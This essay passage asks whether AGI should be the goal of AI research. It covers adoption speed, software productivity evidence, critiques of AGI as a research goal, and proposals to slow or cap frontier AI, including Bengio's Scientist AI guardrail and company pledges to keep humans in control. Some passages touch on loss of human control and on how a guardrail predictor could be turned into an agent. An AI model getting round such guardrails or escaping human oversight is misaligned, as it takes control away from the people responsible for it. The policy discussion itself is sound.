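AlphaFold and GraphCast both had stable tasks because the physics of protein folding and the atmosphere stays the same, even as the climate changes. By contrast, a system trained to answer questions about tax law needs updating whenever a legislature changes the law.

Specialised systems for proteins and weather had plentiful data that matched their tasks, because scientists had spent decades collecting it. A specialised system for negotiating mergers would have far fewer examples, and most of them would be confidential. A general model can draw on what it has learned elsewhere about law, finance and persuasion.

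The predictions were also easy to check. Researchers can compare a weather forecast with the actual weather within days, and a predicted protein structure with a measured one. Developers can therefore find and fix errors without asking an expert to judge every answer.

Specialised systems also suit limited computing budgets. Suppose that sorting an email costs a tenth of a cent with a general model and a hundredth of that with a small specialised model that costs $500,000 to build. A company that sorts ten million emails a day would save $9,900 a day and recover the building cost in about 51 days, while one that sorts 10,000 a day would need about 138 years.

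Building a specialised system takes a lot of human work. Kriuk lists the choices a developer must make, from the type of network to the learning rate and the rule for when to stop training. Kriuk estimates that a typical applied project involves at least 50 such choices and sometimes several hundred, but gives no data for this. At 50 each, a hundred separate services would need 5,000 choices. With general models, some of this work shifts to writing prompts and selecting the documents a model can see.

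Kriuk also objects that a large language model cannot turn itself into a simpler program when one would work better. This is true, but an agent can write, train and run that program. General agents could therefore make specialised systems cheaper, which would give firms more reason to use both.

### Do the benefits wait for intelligence or for adoption?

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI reaching any particular level of ability would immediately transform the economy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" despite their enormous effects. According to the Berkman Klein Center's summary (2025), they reject both utopian and dystopian visions that treat AI as something like a separate species.

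*AI as Normal Technology* separates three stages that people often conflate. Invention produces a new method, innovation turns it into a useful product, and diffusion spreads the product through firms and institutions. In slides for the paper, Narayanan uses software as an example. Language models are the new method, and an AI code editor is a product. Early adopters then use it to make simple apps. Much later, people may change their habits and expect software made for them personally. Progress in the first stage does not guarantee progress in the others, and Narayanan stresses that testing a model does not show whether a product built on it is useful.

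In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose first explosion was unmistakable and which affected world politics immediately. They expect AGI to be harder to recognise and slower to have an effect. Firms would still have to develop products, train staff and reorganise their work, and governments would have to settle the rules. The sectors that improved least would hold back overall growth. Even during the Industrial Revolution, growth averaged less than 3% a year, and the transformation came from decades of such growth.

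An AI system's permission to act can matter as much as its ability. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI cannot outperform medical researchers at their whole job unless society lets it run large experiments on people, which they think society should not and will not allow. They also doubt that a shortage of new findings limits science. They argue that using AI well across the economy matters more for a country than inventing it first.

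They allow one important exception, which is that AI improving itself without limit might cause some sudden effects even if adoption stayed slow. They consider such self-improvement unlikely but admit that they could be wrong. METR's later report that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed makes this exception more relevant, though it concerns the pace of invention, not diffusion.

Narayanan and Kapoor added a companion guide to the essay in September 2025 and are expanding it into a book. In November 2026 Williams still counted Narayanan among the "responsible" sceptics of a rapid transformation. Williams broadly shares their view but knows of no decisive argument for it.

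### The reply from systems that can do whole jobs

Much of the evidence for slow diffusion comes from machines that people had to learn to use. Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors did not supply half the power in American factories until around 1920. Owners had to redesign buildings arranged around a central steam engine. An AI system that could do a whole job might be more like a new employee, who can start work with the existing office and software.

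| Cause of delay | Would a system able to do whole jobs remove it? |
|---|---|
| Staff must learn to use a new tool | Mostly, because the system does the work itself |
| Someone must build a product for each industry | Largely, because it could use existing software or write its own |
| Firms must reorganise | Partly, though the largest gains may still need new ways of working |
| Managers must find out whether it is reliable | Partly, because rare failures take time to appear |
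| Laws and licences require a person | No |
| Building and experiments take time | Only the planning |

New companies could also take market share from firms that are slow to adopt AI. A company that relied on AI from the start and doubled its market share every year would go from 1% to 64% in six years. That is much faster than electrification, but still gradual.

Narayanan and Kapoor are "extremely skeptical" that AI agents will be drop-in replacements for workers, because firms will still need to test the agents and fit them into existing work. Current evidence supports this view of today's agents, which fail on most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The argument is weaker for a future system that could learn a firm's habits, test its own work and redesign the process around it, because that system could do several of the tasks that cause the delays they describe.

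### What happened to software output

Software should be one of the easiest industries for AI to change. Developers already work on computers, automatic tests can check much of their code, and few laws restrict who may write it. Even so, the first studies of output found much larger gains in writing code than in finished software.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He et al., 2026) compared open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, with similar projects that had not. The adopters produced much more code at first, but the gain was temporary. Their code stayed more complex and kept triggering more warnings from automatic checks, and the paper estimated that these problems slowed later work. Most adopters used weaker models than today's, so the temporary gain may not be typical of newer agents.

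Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match the additional releases. The extra software may have been less useful, or more programs may have been competing for the same users. Download counts would also miss programs that people make only for themselves.

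A simple formula shows how such a large increase in coding can produce a small increase in releases. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor of s and leaves the rest unchanged, output grows by a factor of

G = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

A 180% increase in coding activity means that s is 2.8, and a 30% rise in releases means that G is 1.3. Together, these values would imply that coding makes up about 36% of the work behind a release. The rest might include deciding what to build, reviewing code, fixing faults and talking to users. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56%. This is a rough estimate, because 180% is the highest figure found and coding activity is not quite the same as coding speed.

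| Share of the work that AI does | Gain if AI is ten times as fast | Gain if AI takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | 1.5 times | 1.6 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

The right-hand column contains the best economic argument for AGI. If AI does its share of the work in almost no time, automating 50% of the work can at most double output, automating 90% can raise it at most tenfold, and automating 99% can raise it at most a hundredfold. A collection of services that leaves the last tenth of the work to people could therefore deliver much less than a system that does nearly everything.

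That advantage is largest where most of the remaining steps are cognitive, as in software. In the drug example, patients, doctors and regulators take up six of the ten years, so even instant research and decisions would make development only 1.7 times as fast.

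## Should AGI be the goal of AI research?

A researcher can believe AGI would be valuable but still think it is the wrong goal. In AAAI's 2025 survey, 77% of respondents prioritized an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. Even OpenAI, whose mission mentions AGI, has described building it as a means to an end. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that "the true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI", but for AGI to go well for humanity.

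People who object to AGI as a research goal may mean that it is not needed, because other aims would bring the same benefits, or that nobody should build it until some condition is met. A few mean that nobody should ever build it. People often conflate these objections in public debate, although they call for different policies.

### Six traps

In *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 colleagues argue that AGI is a poor goal for the field as a whole. They describe six "traps" that they think talk of AGI makes worse.

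| Trap | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People use one word for different goals and think they agree | News reports treat "AGI" as if everyone knew what it meant |
| Supercharging bad science | Researchers make claims too vague to refute | A paper calls a model's ability to link objects with their visual context "imagination" |
| Presuming value-neutrality | Researchers present choices about what matters as purely technical | A "universal" intelligence score builds in a view of which abilities count |
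| Goal lottery | Luck or incentives pick the goal | Researchers chase top benchmark scores because these bring money and prestige |
| Generality debt | Developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for | A system meant for any environment has no standard conditions to test it under |
| Normalised exclusion | Developers leave out the people and experts whom a system affects | The media repeat claims that AI can replace specialists without asking the specialists |

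Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state their scientific, engineering and social goals much more specifically. They also want the field to pursue many goals at once, for example by dividing computing power more evenly among approaches. Finally, they want users, data annotators, experts from other fields and people affected by AI to help choose the goals.

Most of these traps would also apply to a field with some other vague goal. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about what privacy and fairness mean. If the field must have one overarching goal, they suggest that it be to support and benefit human beings. But people would also disagree about what that means, and someone would have to decide whose benefit counts. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply that there are established ways to check whether a technology meets people's needs, but this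 is much less true of a whole field's research than of a single product such as a hearing aid.

A precise goal doesn't prevent the goal lottery either, since a benchmark score is a very precise goal. The ARC puzzles were partly an attempt to make AI research more varied, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are somewhat sceptical even of them, because the publicity encourages people to chase the score.

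Generality debt is the trap most closely tied to AGI itself. It means postponing decisions about a system because the system is meant to be general. Someone who builds a system to read chest X-rays has to decide which patients it is for and how many errors are acceptable, but can put off such decisions if the system is meant to do everything. Pursuing AGI also makes exclusion worse because current attempts need more computing power than universities can afford, though any equally expensive goal would have the same effect.

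A better definition might therefore remove several of the traps without giving up AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider this reply, using Morris and colleagues' levels as an example, and accept that they cannot rule it out. But they argue that people now attach so many hopes and fears to the word that careful definitions will not stop them from exaggerating. Their position paper does not measure whether groups that aim at AGI do worse science than others.

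### Is it too early to aim at AGI?

Kriuk argues that researchers should not pursue AGI yet. First, most of the open problems that must be solved for any AGI are failures to adapt without human help. For example, a model that forgets old skills has failed to adapt to a new task while keeping what it knew. Second, researchers can measure progress on adaptation, but they have no agreed test for AGI. Third, researchers who aim directly at AGI must either solve these problems along the way or hope to find a system that doesn't need them solved.

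The proposed measure is an "adaptivity index":

α = (1 − h / h_max) × ρ

Here h is the number of settings that people have to choose for each new task, h_max is the number for a hand-tuned specialist system, and ρ is the system's performance as a fraction of the specialist's. If the specialist needs 50 settings, a system that needs five and performs 95% as well scores 0.86. A system that needs 20 settings and matches the specialist scores 0.60, the same as a system that needs none but performs only 60% as well, although the difference in performance would matter to a hospital. Kriuk calls the index crude and admits that developers could game it by moving their choices into training.

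Kriuk's book is an independent monograph that reports no new experiments, so its argument depends on how well it interprets other people's results, and some of those results count against it. Kriuk concedes that scale has enabled models to perform a very wide range of tasks, but large general models have also become better at adapting. They pick up new tasks from a few examples in a prompt, and GPT-6 Astra learned the rules of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people who finish those games. Its developer did not need a programme for eliminating human-chosen settings to achieve this.

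If Kriuk replied that such work is really adaptivity research, every success of direct pursuit would support the argument and no result could count against it. The point about hidden human choices is stronger. OpenAI tripled an earlier model's score on the same games by changing two settings that people had to find. There is also still no established method for lasting learning. These are good reasons to work on adaptation, but they aren't evidence that laboratories aiming at AGI are neglecting it.

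### Proposals to build something else

Some researchers object to AGI because they think people could lose control of it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, would change the kind of AI that the field builds. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own and takes no actions. One part generates theories that could explain the data, and another uses them to answer questions. It weighs all the theories instead of committing to the likeliest:

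P(y | x, D) = Σ P(T | D) × P(y | x, T)

The sum is over the theories T, where x is the question, y is a possible answer and D is the data. Suppose a drug has damaged the livers of test animals. There is a 70% chance that the drug molecule itself is toxic and a 30% chance that the liver needs the protein the drug blocks. A different molecule that blocks the same protein would have a 5% chance of causing damage under the first theory and a 90% chance under the second. The overall probability of damage is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 90%, or 30.5%. A system that used only the more likely theory would estimate it at 5%.

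Bengio would also use Scientist AI as a guardrail. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm and block the action if the chance was too high. But a user could turn the predictor back into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve some aim and carrying it out. Gwern's argument that agents outcompete tools applies here too. Scientist AI was a research plan in 2025, when Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to pursue it.

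A Scientist AI that could answer questions in every field as well as people do would meet some definitions of AGI based on breadth. Bengio therefore objects mainly to agency, and someone could accept his objection and still want general AI.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the non-profit Future of Life Institute, uses "AGI" for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, which is narrower than the usual meaning. The definition excludes AlphaFold, which is highly capable but neither general nor autonomous, and self-driving cars, which are autonomous but not general. Aguirre thinks powerful tools like these can bring most of the benefits people want from AI, so he would not build systems with all three properties.

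To enforce this, he proposes legal limits of 10^27 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations a second for running it, along with strict liability for developers of the most dangerous systems. The training limit is 50 times the compute used to train GPT-4. If training compute grew fourfold a year, the rate given by Epoch AI, the largest training runs would reach the limit within three years of GPT-4's training. A fixed limit weakens as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halved each year, a model trained at the limit after five years would match one that would have needed 32 times the limit at the start.

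The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, is narrower. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton both signed.

The Statement does not ask anyone to stop short of AGI, but following it might require this in practice, depending on how quickly AGI would lead to superintelligence. If human-level AI systems doing research could build superintelligence within months, a government would have very little time to act after AGI arrived and might have to intervene earlier. If the step took decades, people could support the Statement and build AGI now.

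### Calls from inside the companies

In 2026, people who build frontier AI began calling for slower development. ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that senior staff wrote an open letter in July urging the US government to slow development so that safety and security could catch up. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*.

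Amodei (2026) went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still rejects stopping or pausing AI as infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He wants laws that require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators within the companies. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, he would also let the government halt work on a model too powerful to contain easily.

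Amodei also proposes a "speed limit" that would bar a company from using a new frontier model to develop later ones for 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days. The company also delayed pretraining its next model from November to January and used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues in its systems.

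Suppose a company finishes a new frontier model every 120 days. Each model could help develop its successor for 88% of that time with a 14-day wait, but only 25% with a 90-day wait. Research would slow by less than these figures imply, because the company could keep using the previous model during the wait.

Outsiders cannot easily check such promises. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. Safety research is also exempt from the 14-day rule, and Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research. The post accepts that some delay took place, because the company had already disclosed one in its October stock-market listing filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Embedded evaluators could confirm the dates if Anthropic let them publish their findings.

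Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue for limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence becomes, which could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. They write that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control.

Their proposal needs a way to measure how smart a system is, a weakness it shares with many definitions of AGI. Brock (2026) objects in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* that nobody has justified assuming that intelligence comes in amounts. Altman and Brockman suggest using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity is e^L, where L is a model's average loss when predicting text. A loss of 3 gives a perplexity of about 20, as if the model were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

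Perplexity would make a poor limit by itself, because a model can gain an important ability while its average loss hardly changes. It is also a poor measure of human-level ability, because even small language models could predict the next token better than people by 2022. Altman and Brockman seem to recognise the need for other evidence, since they want the first threshold to depend on how well people can monitor a model.

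Common Dreams reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced AI until federal safety rules exist. The statistician Will Fithian wants an immediate stop to training new frontier models and a negotiated agreement with China. He criticised Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, for warning about superintelligence without proposing that Meta slow down.

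| Proposal | On AGI or advanced AI | On superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | Not needed, if it is also highly autonomous | Not needed, and more dangerous |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | No position | Not yet |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Not yet | Never, unless Congress changes the law |
| Amodei | Continue more slowly | Continue more slowly |
| Altman and Brockman | Continue | Only within limits, and never at the cost of human control |

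### What waiting would cost

The first argument for continuing is that people would lose the benefits of AI while they waited. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, expects AI to let people do far more than steam engines or electricity did. Amodei, who trained as a biologist, went into AI because he thought it would become the best way to speed up medical research. World output is more than $110 trillion a year, so each year of delay to a technology that would raise it by 10% would cost over $11 trillion.

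The philosopher Nick Bostrom puts the argument in terms of lives in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since everyone alive today will die eventually without it. Suppose people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they would live for about 1,400 more. With a probability p that it kills everyone instead, building it raises life expectancy if

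(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any p below 97%. The limit is that high because the gain in lifespan is enormous. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

The inequality also compares building superintelligence with never building it, so it doesn't show that anyone should hurry. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. If the risk of catastrophe is 20% now and a year of safety work would cut it to below about 19.4%, more of the people alive today would survive if developers waited. Bostrom's fuller models do consider delay, and he generally favours moving quickly until AGI is within reach, then being ready to pause briefly before full deployment, when safety researchers can learn most from the real system.

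Bostrom deliberately considers only people who are already alive. Including future generations favours more caution, because they would lose everything if humanity went extinct but very little from a delay of a few years.

These are arguments that AGI, or what follows from it, would be desirable, but they apply only to benefits that narrower systems could not provide. For example, a pause in training general agents need not delay a new drug that AlphaFold, a narrow system, helped to design.

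### If we don't build it, will someone else?

Companies may also pursue AGI because of competition. The Business Times quotes Amodei as saying that a six-week delay is "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Two companies that would both rather wait than race may still race if each most fears waiting alone and neither can check what the other is doing. Altman and Brockman complain of a similar problem, since OpenAI has to make safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

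Dario Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, his June essay proposed an alliance of democracies that would use supply chains and export controls to keep autocracies out. Critics cited by Common Dreams compare this reasoning to the nuclear arms race. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up, says that China is also worried about extinction and that it is too early to give up on an international agreement.

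Competition between companies or states is not evidence that AGI would be good. It means that one company's restraint may achieve little. Competition between states also gives a reason to prefer that one country builds AGI before another, but that reason matters only if somebody is going to build it anyway. Both arguments would be much weaker if rivals could verify that everyone had stopped.

A third argument is that nobody can separate general ability from useful ability. Customers want an agent that understands vague instructions, uses any software, learns a firm's habits and notices its own mistakes. A company developing such an agent would be working on most of what current systems lack for AGI, even if AGI were not its stated goal. General models have also overtaken some specialised ones in medicine, programming and mathematics, so companies have commercial reasons to keep making their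 models more general.

This is partly right, but breadth is only one of the properties that worry Bengio and Aguirre. A company can sell a very broad model and still require a person to approve its actions, or bar it from helping to train its successor. AlphaFold and GraphCast show that some valuable systems need no breadth. Like the argument from competition, this one is about what people are likely to build, and it doesn't show that they should build it. It does weaken the hope that choosing a different goal would be enough, because a laboratory could give up AGI as a goal and still reach it by improving its products in response to customer complaints.
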